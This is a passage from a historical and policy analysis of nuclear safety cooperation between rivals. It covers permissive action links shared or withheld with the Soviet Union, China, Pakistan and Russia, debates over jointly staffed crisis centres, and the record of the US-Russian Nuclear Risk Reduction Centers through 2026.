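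According to descriptions published in the 1980s, designers built later locks deep inside the weapon and added a protective covering. If someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock, the weapon disables itself and has to go back to the factory. Codes grew to six digits and then twelve, and one lock could accept several codes, which let commanders release some groups of weapons while others stayed locked. The new locks spread slowly, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical ones.

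An engineer can understand a coded switch from a short description and design one without help. A lock built into the weapon is much harder to explain because its design depends on the weapon's design.

### How Moscow heard about the locks

A press article described the idea in 1961, before Kennedy's order. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, general counsel of the US defence department, spoke about the locks in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The subject came up again in 1963 at a meeting of Pugwash, a network of scientists from both sides of the Cold War who met unofficially to discuss the nuclear danger. Word also went through a contact in Chicago.

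None of this required an American official to hand a Soviet official a document, the Senate to approve an agreement, or Moscow to admit that it needed advice. The Soviet Union had excellent weapons designers, and the most useful thing they could learn was that the Americans considered such a lock practical and worth the money. Even if the Soviets did not copy the lock, knowing about it meant their leaders could worry a little less about an American or allied officer starting a war on his own.

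Americans raised the locks with the Soviet Union later, in 1971, but found no interest, and the approach seems to have had no result. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in his 2004 memoir that the Soviets relied instead on "people watching people who watched still other people".

### Whether the Soviet Union copied them

By 1991 the Soviet Union certainly had coded locks of some kind. Gennady Pavlov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear systems for 30 years, and Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September, a month after the failed coup against Gorbachev. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), they said that all Soviet long-range weapons on land and at sea had electronic locks that opened only with codes from the leadership. American submarine missiles had no such locks at the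 time. Blair considered Soviet safeguards much stricter than those of any other nuclear power, but Pavlov warned that the 15,000 smaller battlefield weapons had fewer locks.

The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* describes a similar system, in which officers must type "enabling" codes into the control systems, in some cases at the launch site, before missiles can fire. This may explain part of the conflict with Reed's account, because such a code does much the same job as a PAL while the warhead is on the missile but doesn't lock the warhead itself.

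It is much harder to show that the Soviet Union got the idea from the Americans. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Soviet devices similar to PALs came "much later" than the first deployments. At first the Soviet Union had less need for them. Special units kept the warheads in storage, and early missiles stood on duty without them, so a missile crew could not have started a nuclear war on its own. Moscow also gave its allies little chance to misuse its weapons. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, recounts that Moscow did not even tell its East European allies it was putting missiles in Cuba.

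The need to prevent unauthorised launches grew in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union deployed missiles in underground silos with the warheads already fitted. Its engineers then designed a command system that physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command to open the channels for the order. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

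Soviet engineers therefore had a strong reason of their own to develop locks a few years after McNaughton's speech. They may still have learned something from it, but Podvig describes the Soviet record as fragmentary, and the 1991 testimony doesn't link the Soviet locks to anything the Americans had said. The American disclosures took little effort and probably did no harm, but there is no proof that they made Soviet weapons safer.

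The Soviet system had weaknesses despite its strict locks. Roald Sagdeyev, a Soviet physicist, had once suggested, without success, that American and Soviet experts work more closely on command and control. After the coup, he told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Soviet command-and-control computers came "from the Stone Age", and he urged Washington to send better ones.

### The case for keeping quiet

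A modern lock can permanently disable the weapon it protects. This is useful against a thief, but an enemy who knew what triggered the mechanism could look for ways to trigger it. The owner might not find out until it needed the weapons. Explaining the locks in detail would have taught the Soviet Union about the part of an American weapon best able to stop that weapon from working. Reagan's advisers had the same worry about joint control of missile defences.

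The secret might also have spread beyond the governments Washington told. A state with its own arsenal gains little from knowing how to get past an American lock, since it would first have to steal an American weapon and already has plenty of its own. A terrorist group or a state without nuclear weapons could gain a great deal. Washington would have had to trust each government with which it shared the information to protect it for decades as carefully as its own secrets.

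Contact between experts can also be a good way to collect intelligence. In 1982 Agnew, the retired director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He went as a private citizen. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) quotes his cheerful account of walking through the tunnels, asking his hosts for rock samples, and taking them home for Los Alamos to analyse. American scientists wanted to identify the rock because it affects the shock waves that other countries use to estimate the size of an explosion. The Chinese had agreed to let him take the samples, but an official worried about secrets could still cite the visit as a clear example of how such contact gives them away.

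The other main objection was that safer weapons might make a rival bolder. In the 1960s, opponents of sharing reportedly argued that a Soviet Union with good locks would be more willing to put its forces on full alert. American experience made this plausible. US commanders resisted PALs for years, and came to accept them partly because the locks let them spread their weapons out in a crisis, making the weapons harder to destroy, without losing control of them.

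This effect could cancel the benefit of locks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon kept ready without a lock has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of unauthorised use, and a lock reduces this to 1 in a million. A state with 100 ready weapons and no locks runs a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. Locks reduce this to about 1 in 10,000, but if they persuade its leaders to keep 2,000 weapons ready, the risk rises to about 1 in 500, twice the original risk. In this example, locks reduce the danger of unauthorised use only if the number of ready weapons grows less than tenfold. Having more weapons ready also increases the potential damage if a false alarm misleads leaders into ordering a launch, which locks do not prevent.

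The political scientist Peter Feaver later made a similar point about other nuclear states. A government that doesn't fully trust its own officers may keep its weapons in pieces or locked away from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, which is clumsy but safe. If it receives good locks, it may feel able to assemble the weapons and hand them to the armed forces.

A president who helped a rival in this way could also expect political trouble at home. Nobody would be able to point to an accident that the help had prevented, but if a secret leaked, opponents could easily accuse the president of giving nuclear technology to the enemy.

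Despite these objections, Dan Caldwell, an American political scientist, proposed in 1987 that the United States share permissive action links (PALs), the locks on its nuclear weapons. The argument that locks would make a rival bolder was weaker for the Soviet Union by then than in 1962, because Moscow already had thousands of weapons on alert. The argument about secrets was also weaker, because Caldwell could describe the locks in an open journal, so Washington could say a good deal about them without revealing anything new. Washington would still have had to decide whether to explain how to build one when the other side asked.

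### Ding on simple and complex locks

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States has helped some rivals make their nuclear weapons safer and not others. He used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases: the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China from 1990 to 1999, Pakistan from 1998 to 2003, and Russia from 1994 to 2007. He found that much depends on how complicated the technology is. Washington could share the idea of a simple lock with a state it deeply distrusted, but sharing complex locks required engineers on the two sides who already trusted one another.

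The reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. A manual can give a part's dimensions and test temperature, but it is much less useful for teaching someone to recognise a small fault that will matter after fifteen years in storage, or to tell which of several sensible designs will cause trouble. Engineers usually learn these things from colleagues who have made such mistakes before.

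A government supplying a complex lock to another could deliver it as a sealed box or explain how it works. A sealed box would keep the supplier's secrets fairly safe, but the recipient would worry about a back door, a hidden feature that lets a supplier disable, watch or enter the equipment. A full explanation would let the recipient check the lock or build its own, which would remove much of that fear but expose the supplier's designs. A simple lock avoids the problem because the recipient needs only the idea to build one.

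Engineers who know each other can find options between the sealed box and full disclosure. They learn which questions the other side is not allowed to answer, so they are less likely to mistake silence for deception. They can start with something harmless and move to more sensitive subjects if that goes well. They can also tell their own governments, with some authority, what the other side actually wants. But this takes years, and someone has to permit it before it has produced much.

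### China

When Agnew visited Lop Nur, Chinese weapons scientists asked him many questions about the American programme, most of which he did not answer. They also asked for help with PALs, and he agreed to take the request back to Washington. Energy department officials said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, a position Agnew thought very short-sighted.

The legal objection to sharing locks with China was weaker than it sounds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help states without nuclear weapons make them. A lock is not a weapon, and the treaty counts China as a nuclear power because it tested a bomb before 1967. American secrecy laws might have been a better reason for refusing.

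Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried to revive the idea of cooperation. In a May 1994 paper for the energy department, he and his colleagues argued that China relied on careful procedures, rather than design features, to keep its weapons safe. It appeared, for example, that an accidental explosion at one point in a Chinese weapon might set off a nuclear reaction, which American designers had long worked to rule out. They also thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusal had not kept the technology from China, and Washington had missed a chance to learn about Chinese weapons.

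Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory that October. His hosts were particularly interested in cooperating on the safety and security of nuclear weapons, and he recommended this as one of four areas for joint work, along with basic science, non-proliferation and the conversion of military research to civilian use. The State Department approved only non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the government supervised the contacts. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

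Joint projects under the narrower programme began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two countries demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear materials at a civilian institute in Beijing. But civilian scientists handled most of the permitted subjects. A former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting materials and related tasks. Hecker had hoped that easier work would build enough trust for work on weapons safety, but the easier work mostly didn't involve the weapons designers, and the Americans lost touch with those they had got to know.

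In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China possessed details of seven American warheads, including the modern W88. A U.S. House committee under Christopher Cox investigated, and in early 1999 the press reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. The political backlash ended cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories.

A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage that April. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel nevertheless recommended a separate assessment of the scientific contacts, including their possible value for safety and for command and control. The fear of losing secrets to China was well founded, but the espionage finding did not establish that the exchanges had caused the loss or that ending them would protect anything.

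Hecker is not a neutral witness, since he ran the accused laboratory and had promoted the exchanges. But secrecy alone does not easily explain what happened next in his account. When American officials tried to resume the work after 2003, the Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Neither statement would have put a design at risk. The Bush administration was willing to call the cooperation legal but could not agree to call it beneficial, and the Obama administration did not sign such a letter either.

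Some work continued outside official channels. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that Stanford University ran joint technical projects with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, building on long relationships between scientists. Unofficial talks on nuclear security took place near Beijing in July 2026, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that helped to host them, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement.

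This case only partly supports Ding's account. The engineers did not fully trust each other, and Hecker thought they would need more trust before they could work on weapons safety. But their trust was growing while their contacts lasted. Officials in Washington were less trusting, and they would not allow the contacts that might have built more trust.

### Pakistan and the fear of a back door

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might get hold of one, which gave them an unusually strong reason to help Pakistan protect its weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million to help secure the arsenal, including on training, helicopters and night-vision goggles. The administration did not supply permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks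 that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon.

Both sides had objections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts Pakistan as a state without nuclear weapons even though it has them, so the legal objection was more serious than it had been for China. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a back door that would let the United States disable their weapons.

Even an honest American offer could not have removed Pakistan's fear of a hidden back door. Repeated tests could show that a lock opened with the right code, but they could miss a back door that stayed inactive until it received a special signal, which nobody would send before a war. To rule one out, Pakistani engineers would have had to understand every component and be sure that the locks they received matched the one they had studied. That would have required the Americans to reveal most of what they wanted to hide.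 Pakistan had particular reason to worry because Americans had openly discussed what to do if the Pakistani government lost control of the weapons.

The help that Pakistan did accept did not directly involve the warheads. It included goggles, for example, which could not disable the arsenal even if they were faulty or bugged. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have Pakistan's own coded locks.

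The Americans also had reason to fear that information they shared with Pakistan would reach other countries. A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, had been selling uranium enrichment technology abroad through a network that came to light in 2003 and 2004. American and Pakistani engineers might have overcome some of this suspicion if they had worked together for years, but they had little opportunity to work together because Pakistan had built its bomb in secret and against American opposition.

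### The exchange with Russia

Cooperation on complex technology went furthest with Russia. American and Russian weapons scientists had met before the Soviet Union collapsed, notably in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. From 1992 their laboratories worked together directly to protect Russian weapons and materials during the turmoil after the collapse. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information about the safety and security of warheads, and the exchange lasted until 2007.

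The engineers had to discuss devices whose details they were not allowed to reveal. One solution was "negative guidance", in which an engineer listens to a colleague's plan and indicates which approaches will not work, without describing a secret design. Richard Ullman reported in 1989 that American experts had used this method with French weapons designers in the 1970s, when secrecy rules restricted what the Americans could tell them. It is well suited to passing on tacit knowledge, because much of what an experienced engineer knows is which attractive ideas to avoid.

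Negative guidance still reveals some information. Each yes or no answer can halve the number of possible designs, so ten well-chosen questions could distinguish between 1,024 of them. A determined intelligence officer could use such questions to reconstruct a secret. The person answering has to notice where the questions are leading, and it helps to have known the questioner long enough to judge whether he wants to fix a problem or work out the design.

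The exchange also included TOBOS, a joint monitoring project. Monitoring is a convenient area for rivals to work on together because the equipment can operate from outside a weapon or its container, so both sides can study the sensors without opening the warhead. An unexplained feature in a sensor is also less alarming than one in a lock that can disable a weapon. Each country can keep its own guards and records in case the equipment fails.

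The work with Russia was easier because the two sides were equals. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had conducted about 45. Hecker writes that the Americans and Russians worked as peers, whereas China would clearly have had more to learn. When both sides have experience to offer, each can expect something in return for what it reveals, and officials can better answer the charge that they are giving secrets away.

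The exchange was still only a limited success. Neither country had to install the other's locks, so Russia's deterrent never depended on American locks being free of back doors. The exchange shows that former enemies could discuss complex safeguards for thirteen years, but not that they could supply them to each other.

### How far the four cases support Ding

| Case | Technology | Earlier ties between weapons engineers | Outcome |
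|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple coded lock | Very few | Americans explained the idea |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex weapons safety and security | Growing, then restricted | Work on nuclear materials only; ended in 1999 |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Very few | Help with guarding weapons, but no PALs |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex warhead safety and security | Established | Technical exchange for thirteen years |

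Ding considers other explanations for this pattern. The most obvious is that states help their friends and refuse their enemies. This fits Russia in the 1990s. But American officials spoke about PALs only two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington was on much better terms with China in 1994 than it had been with Moscow in 1962. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because telling a rival that a lock exists is a much smaller step than helping it build one. Political relations explain the outcomes fairly well among the three cases that involved complex technology.

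Legal limits explain the American refusals less well than the fear of giving away secrets does. Officials cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they refused to help China, but the treaty gave China and Russia the same status as nuclear-weapon states, and the United States signed an agreement on warhead security with Russia. The treaty was a greater obstacle to helping Pakistan, but the United States still found lawful ways to give Pakistan considerable other help when it wanted to.

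The fear of making a rival bolder predicts three of the outcomes about as well as Ding's theory does. Russia already had thousands of weapons ready to launch, so better security was unlikely to make it much more aggressive. China and Pakistan had small arsenals, and locks might have encouraged them to keep more weapons assembled and ready. The exception is the Soviet Union in 1962. It stored most of its warheads separately, so this fear should have stopped American officials from telling it about locks. But they may not have known how the warheads were stored, in which case their openness would be weak evidence of how much they worried.

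Four cases cannot settle which of these explanations is best, especially when a researcher chose them because something interesting happened. Only one involved a simple lock, and only one involved a successful exchange of complex technology. If chance had changed either outcome, the pattern would look quite different. The United States was also the potential supplier in all four. Russia may have helped China with PALs, which would be a valuable fifth case because the two had been bitter enemies until the 1980s and their weapons laboratories began working together only in 1992. However, very little about it is public.

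Trust between engineers is also hard to separate from political permission. The Americans and Russians came to trust each other partly because their governments let them meet, and the meetings were allowed to continue partly because the first ones went well. Interviewees may exaggerate the importance of these relationships because they spent years building them.

The most useful case would be one in which the engineers trusted each other but their governments did not, and China between 1994 and 1998 comes closest. American and Chinese weapons scientists wanted to work together on safety, but Washington's fear of losing secrets stopped the project before anyone had decided which secrets it would involve. Trust between engineers may be necessary for sharing a complex lock, as Ding argues, but it is not sufficient.

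## Jointly staffed crisis centres and the case for separate ones

A crisis centre could be an ordinary office with maps, telephones and a few officers who speak both languages. It needs no secret technology, so a government could join one without revealing a weapon design or waiting years for its rival to keep a promise. In the early 1980s several prominent Americans proposed that American and Soviet officers run such a centre together. The two governments settled for separate centres in Washington and Moscow, which were linked by satellite and began work in 1988. Their record gives some basis for judging whether the officers needed to work in the same room.

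### Who wanted a joint staff

While William Perry was in charge of research and engineering at the US defence department, a computer fault at the North American air defence command produced a false warning of a large Soviet attack. In early 1983 he told colleagues at Stanford University about the incident and outlined a joint centre with two stations, one in each capital, where Americans and Soviets would work side by side. According to *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, the staff could exchange information and consult each other to clear up an accident or any misunderstandings that might follow.

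William Ury, a negotiation specialist at Harvard, proposed much the same design. In 1982 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had asked his colleagues to apply their work on negotiation to the superpowers. Ury interviewed American experts, visited Soviet ones and helped write a report for the government. Its main recommendation, as The Harvard Crimson reported in April 1984, was a centre where military officers from both countries would watch for dangerous situations together. *Beyond the Hotline*, the book that followed, which the Los Angeles Times reviewed, proposed that Soviet officers sit with Americans in Washington and Americans with Soviets in Moscow, with a permanent video conference connecting the two groups. Technical experts would check information and advise leaders, giving them more time and better facts before anyone fired.

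One of Ury's examples weakens his case, though. During the 1967 Middle East war, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the Washington-Moscow hot line to warn President Johnson that Moscow would act if Americans were taking part in Israeli air attacks on Egypt. Johnson denied it, and the Soviets checked their own intelligence and found that the denial was true. The two sides had resolved the question with a message and an independent check, without a joint staff.

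The senators associated with the idea were more cautious than Perry or Ury. In 1982 Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson won an amendment requiring the Pentagon to evaluate several ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, including "crisis control centers". Nunn and Warner also set up a working group, whose members included Perry, former defence secretary James Schlesinger and retired general Brent Scowcroft. In November 1983 the group recommended a separate centre in each capital, open 24 hours a day and connected to its own country's leaders. Each side would also post liaison officers to the other's centre. The group did not yet ask for a joint staff, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) describes this arrangement as "a first step toward jointly manned centers".

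The resolution the Senate passed in 1984, by 82 votes to none, was more modest still. It called for centres in Washington and Moscow, linked by modern communications, and listed five things they might do. Three concerned other countries or terrorists who might get or use a nuclear weapon, where Washington and Moscow had the same interest. The other two were to explain military activities that the other side might misunderstand in a crisis, and to hold a regular dialogue about nuclear forces and doctrines.

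### What one room could add

Officers who share an office can ask each other follow-up questions immediately. Over months they also learn how their counterparts' system works, what normal activity looks like and which colleagues tend to exaggerate. Written messages convey much less of this, and a crisis that lasts for days would give officers time to use what they had learned.

A joint staff would be less useful in a false alarm that lasts a few minutes. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. If an American officer beside him had said that the United States had launched nothing, this should have barely changed Petrov's estimate of the chance of a real attack. An American officer would have said the same during a real attack, either to deceive the Soviets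 or because nobody had told him about it.

The officer could have changed that estimate only with evidence that was hard to fake, such as a live view of American missile bases or command posts. Military secrecy rules exist largely to keep rivals from seeing such things. The joint centre would have been most useful in a false alarm if each side had shown the other what it least wanted to show, so it would still have raised fears of exposing secrets even though it held none itself.

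### The Pentagon's objections

On 11 April 1983 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sent Congress the evaluation it had demanded. He recommended four other measures: a fast fax connection for the hot line, a direct link between the two countries' military headquarters, better data links between each government and its embassy in the other's capital, and an international agreement to consult if terrorists caused a nuclear incident. In a statement the next day, Reagan (1983) emphasised the proposals for better communications, and in May he accepted all four measures.

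Weinberger's department considered a multinational crisis centre in a neutral country unworkable and a US-Soviet centre premature. It feared that Soviet staff would use a joint centre to spy and to spread false information. The centre might also become a "cumbersome, extra layer" in decisions, delaying leaders when they most needed to act quickly. It would also give Moscow a recognised place in the discussion of every crisis, including some that Soviet involvement would make worse. In a dispute between two American allies, for instance, Washington might not want Soviet officers taking part.

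Spying is a good reason to prefer separate centres. Even without seeing classified documents, an officer in a joint centre can notice who is called away, how long an answer takes and which questions make people nervous. With separate centres, each government decides what to send. The risk of false information is a much weaker reason, because a government can lie as easily by fax as in person. The objection that a joint centre would delay decisions depends on the kind of crisis. A president with less than ten minutes to decide has no time to confer, but in a false alarm the greatest danger is acting too soon.

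The department left open the possibility of a joint centre later, suggesting that experience with the military link might show how to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. But the Soviets were also unenthusiastic about the military link, so no such experience was soon available. In April 1984 the State Department told the Senate committee that the administration preferred to explore its own four measures before proposing any new centres.

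### Blechman and Krepon's separate centres

Barry Blechman, a defence analyst, had belonged to the Nunn-Warner group. In early 1986 he and Michael Krepon worked out a design that dropped the joint staff. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon, 1986) proposed separate centres in Washington and Moscow, each with a full-time staff from the host country. Liaison officers from the other country's embassy could visit only with an escort.

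Blechman and Krepon listed four risks. Moscow might use the centres to spread disinformation or to obtain sensitive intelligence, extra messages might confuse Americans about Soviet intentions, and private talks between the superpowers might upset other countries. Some of these risks were also on the Pentagon's list, but Blechman and Krepon thought that such risks came with any dealings between the two countries, that competent officials could manage them, and that the benefits were clearly greater. The risks also applied to the separate centres they proposed, so they are not in themselves an argument against a joint staff.

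Blechman and Krepon's better argument was about what the centres should do. No office in either country had the sole job of reducing nuclear risk, so more urgent business kept pushing that work aside. A small permanent staff could begin by exchanging data and the notices that existing agreements required, and later plan for cases such as nuclear terrorism. Because the work was technical, it might continue when relations were bad. They thought it unwise to use the centres to settle disputes, which would remain the job of diplomats and national leaders. A centre with so little to negotiate has less need for staff from both countries to work in the same place.

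### Soviet doubts

Soviet commentators were unsure what the centres were for and suspicious of American motives for proposing them. Blechman and Krepon thought Moscow might agree if Washington could ease Soviet fears that the centres would be misused, and if relations between the two countries improved.

It is not clear which government did more to narrow the plan. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut it down to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, found evidence against this in declassified CIA reports on the talks. The American delegation had suggested various roles for the centres, including giving notice of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation had insisted that they handle only nuclear matters.

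This evidence concerns the centres' duties, not their staffing. By the time the talks began, the Pentagon had already argued against a joint centre, and influential supporters such as Blechman had stopped asking for one. There is little reason to think Washington offered the Soviets a joint staff. They might well have refused it, since they did not welcome even a direct communications link between the two militaries.

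### The 1987 agreement

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Geneva in November 1985 to let experts explore the idea, and the experts met twice in 1986. At Reykjavik that October, a dispute over missile defence prevented a far larger agreement, but both leaders said they were pleased with the experts' progress and approved formal negotiations. After two short rounds of talks in 1987, Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement in Washington on 15 September. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) opened on 1 April 1988.

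The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance publishes the full text as *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Under the agreement, each government runs a centre in its own capital and staffs it as it sees fit. The Americans put theirs in the State Department and the Soviets put theirs in the defence ministry. Representatives of the two centres meet at least once a year to discuss how the link is working. The agreement has no end date, but either government can leave on twelve months' notice.

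The centres mainly exchange notices that other agreements require. Either side may also send any other message as a gesture of goodwill. The American government says the centres have no role in managing crises and do not replace the hot line, which is reserved for heads of government.

In the original system, an operator fed a page into a fax machine and a satellite carried it to an identical machine in the other capital. The system had two satellite circuits, one on a Western network and one on a Soviet network. The Americans sent messages in English and the Soviets in Russian, and the receiving side translated them. Operators could also type short notes to each other to coordinate the traffic.

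To keep outsiders from reading the messages, a device combined each one with random data from a floppy disk. The usual method is to flip a digit of the message wherever the random data contain a 1. For example, the message 1011 and the random digits 0110 produce 1101. A receiver with the same random digits can reverse the step, while an eavesdropper without them learns nothing, as long as the digits are random and used only once. Each government supplied the other with the disks through its embassy.

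The Soviet Union bought the equipment, security devices and spare parts from the United States. Pakistan later feared that American locks for its nuclear weapons would contain a back door. Moscow had less reason to fear one in the American machines in its defence ministry, because a back door in a fax machine could not disable a missile, and most of what passed through the machine was going to Washington anyway. A hidden microphone would have been a real danger, but Soviet technicians could guard against it by keeping the machine away from sensitive conversations.

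### Notice of missile launches

At first the centres carried notices of missile launches under two older agreements, which did not cover every launch. The 1971 agreement on accidents covered only planned launches that would go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other country. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with dangers to ships and aircraft.

The Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement, which Shultz and Shevardnadze signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, filled most of the gaps. Each side must notify the other through the NRRCs at least 24 hours before launching any long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, giving the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area.

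Advance launch notices are more believable than a denial made during an alarm because the receiving side can check them. If Washington announces one launch from California towards a specified area of the Pacific, Russian officers know when and where to look. If they saw several missiles, or one on a different course, they would know at once that the notice was wrong. They therefore don't need to trust the United States, and a joint staff would add little.

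### What the centres have carried

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, or about five a day. By its tenth anniversary it had sent and received 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements. Traffic later grew under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under that treaty alone.

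American staff translate each incoming message immediately and pass it to the departments that need it. Operators test the line every two hours. Because the governments have already agreed on the format and authorised the exchange, no senior official has to decide each time whether to contact the other side, and notices can go out even when the two foreign ministers are refusing to speak.

Separate centres were also easy to extend. Ukraine and Kazakhstan set up their own links with Washington after the Soviet Union collapsed. The American centre began handling notices about conventional and chemical weapons, and from 2013 it exchanged notices with Russia about cyber incidents. Adding a country to a separate centre required only another line and an agreed form, whereas governments would have had to negotiate a place for each new country's officers in a joint office in Moscow or Washington.

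The best-known unscheduled message dates from 11 September 2001. After the attacks on New York and Washington, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness, and wanted Russia to know why. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the American NRRC, which was in a different building, to tell Moscow of the change and add, "This is not directed at Russia". Vladimir Putin was also the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day.

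Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, when Norway's advance notice reached the Russian foreign ministry but not the officers watching the radar. They think the Russian NRRC would have got the notice to the right people. This is plausible, since the centre was inside the defence ministry, but someone there would still have had to pass the notice on.

### What the numbers cannot prove

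Both governments used the link, and the more than 25,000 notifications sent over it show that it was reliable. The count doesn't show whether the link prevented any wars, because it depends mostly on what the treaties required. New START obliged the two sides to report many routine movements of missiles and bombers, so a change in its rules could have doubled the count without making anyone safer.

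Unscheduled messages would be better evidence of how the centres perform in a crisis, but there are few of them. According to counts published by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American centre exchanged 12,892 New START notifications from 2017 to 2022, and 76 "service and miscellaneous" messages with all its partners combined. Many of those 76 were presumably routine maintenance.

The absence of a nuclear war doesn't settle the question either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of accidental war between the two countries was 1% without the centres and 0.5% with them. The chance of getting through 38 years without such a war would be about 68% without the centres and 83% with them. Peace would be likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence that the centres halved the risk.

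The events of September 2001 are hard to interpret for the same reason. The attacks had been televised worldwide, and Russian officers might have guessed why American forces were on alert. The message was sensible, took little effort to send and removed some doubt, but nobody can say what would have happened without it. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START and has good reason to value the channel. She and Zhukov argue that the centres have helped limit misunderstandings, but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect.

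The record therefore supports separate centres for routine notices, which they have handled well for decades. It supports them less clearly for crisis management, which Perry and Ury had in mind, because no joint centre ever operated during a US-Soviet crisis and the NRRCs were not meant to manage one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the link continued to carry notices but gave neither side a way to deal with Putin's nuclear threats. A joint staff might not have done so either, since the threats were deliberate rather than the result of a misunderstanding.

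### The link in 2026

The exchange continued at first after the invasion. The two sides sent each other 2,073 New START notifications in 2022, up from 1,704 the year before. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but the United States kept sending notifications until that June, hoping Russia would resume.

Russia promised to keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement, which does not depend on New START. According to the Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov would not say whether that agreement covered every test that New START had covered.

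New START, under which the US and Russia had sent most of their messages through the centres, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally. The Russian military commentator Igor Korotchenko told TASS, the state news agency, that the two countries should at least keep exchanging launch notices, which he described as a practice under New START.

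Russia and the United States apparently still exchange launch notices. On 12 August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches, including the class of missile, the launch area and the planned direction. Russia was not among the signatories listed in Lenta.ru's *Заявление более 40 стран по баллистике* (2026). Ten days later the Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound and said it was not addressed to Russia. According to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), the ministry's reason was that Russia already sends such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis.

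RT is a Russian state outlet, and the ministry was defending itself against criticism and did not name the NRRCs or the 1988 agreement. But Washington would know at once if the notices had stopped, so the claim would be awkward to invent. The 1987 agreement did not expire with New START, and both governments had earlier committed to using the centres for launch notices. Most likely the link still works and carries far fewer messages than it did in 2022.

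## The missile warning centre that was agreed in 2000 and never opened

In 1998 the American and Russian presidents revived the idea of having officers from both countries work in one room, which their predecessors had dropped in 1987. This time the officers would watch for missile launches. In June 2000 the two governments signed an agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in Moscow, which included a street address and a staff list that covered even the kitchen. The centre was due to open a year later but never did. For years officials gave the same explanation, that the governments had not settled who would pay Russian taxes on the project or who would pay for any damage.

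### The rocket alarm and the 1998 statement

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket launched from the Norwegian coast. It carried scientific instruments, but the Russians thought it might be an American attack. President Yeltsin reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase and stood down after the operators determined that the rocket would not land in Russia. Bleek (2001), in *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal*, cites a Pentagon official who called the alarm one of the main reasons for a later agreement on launch notices.

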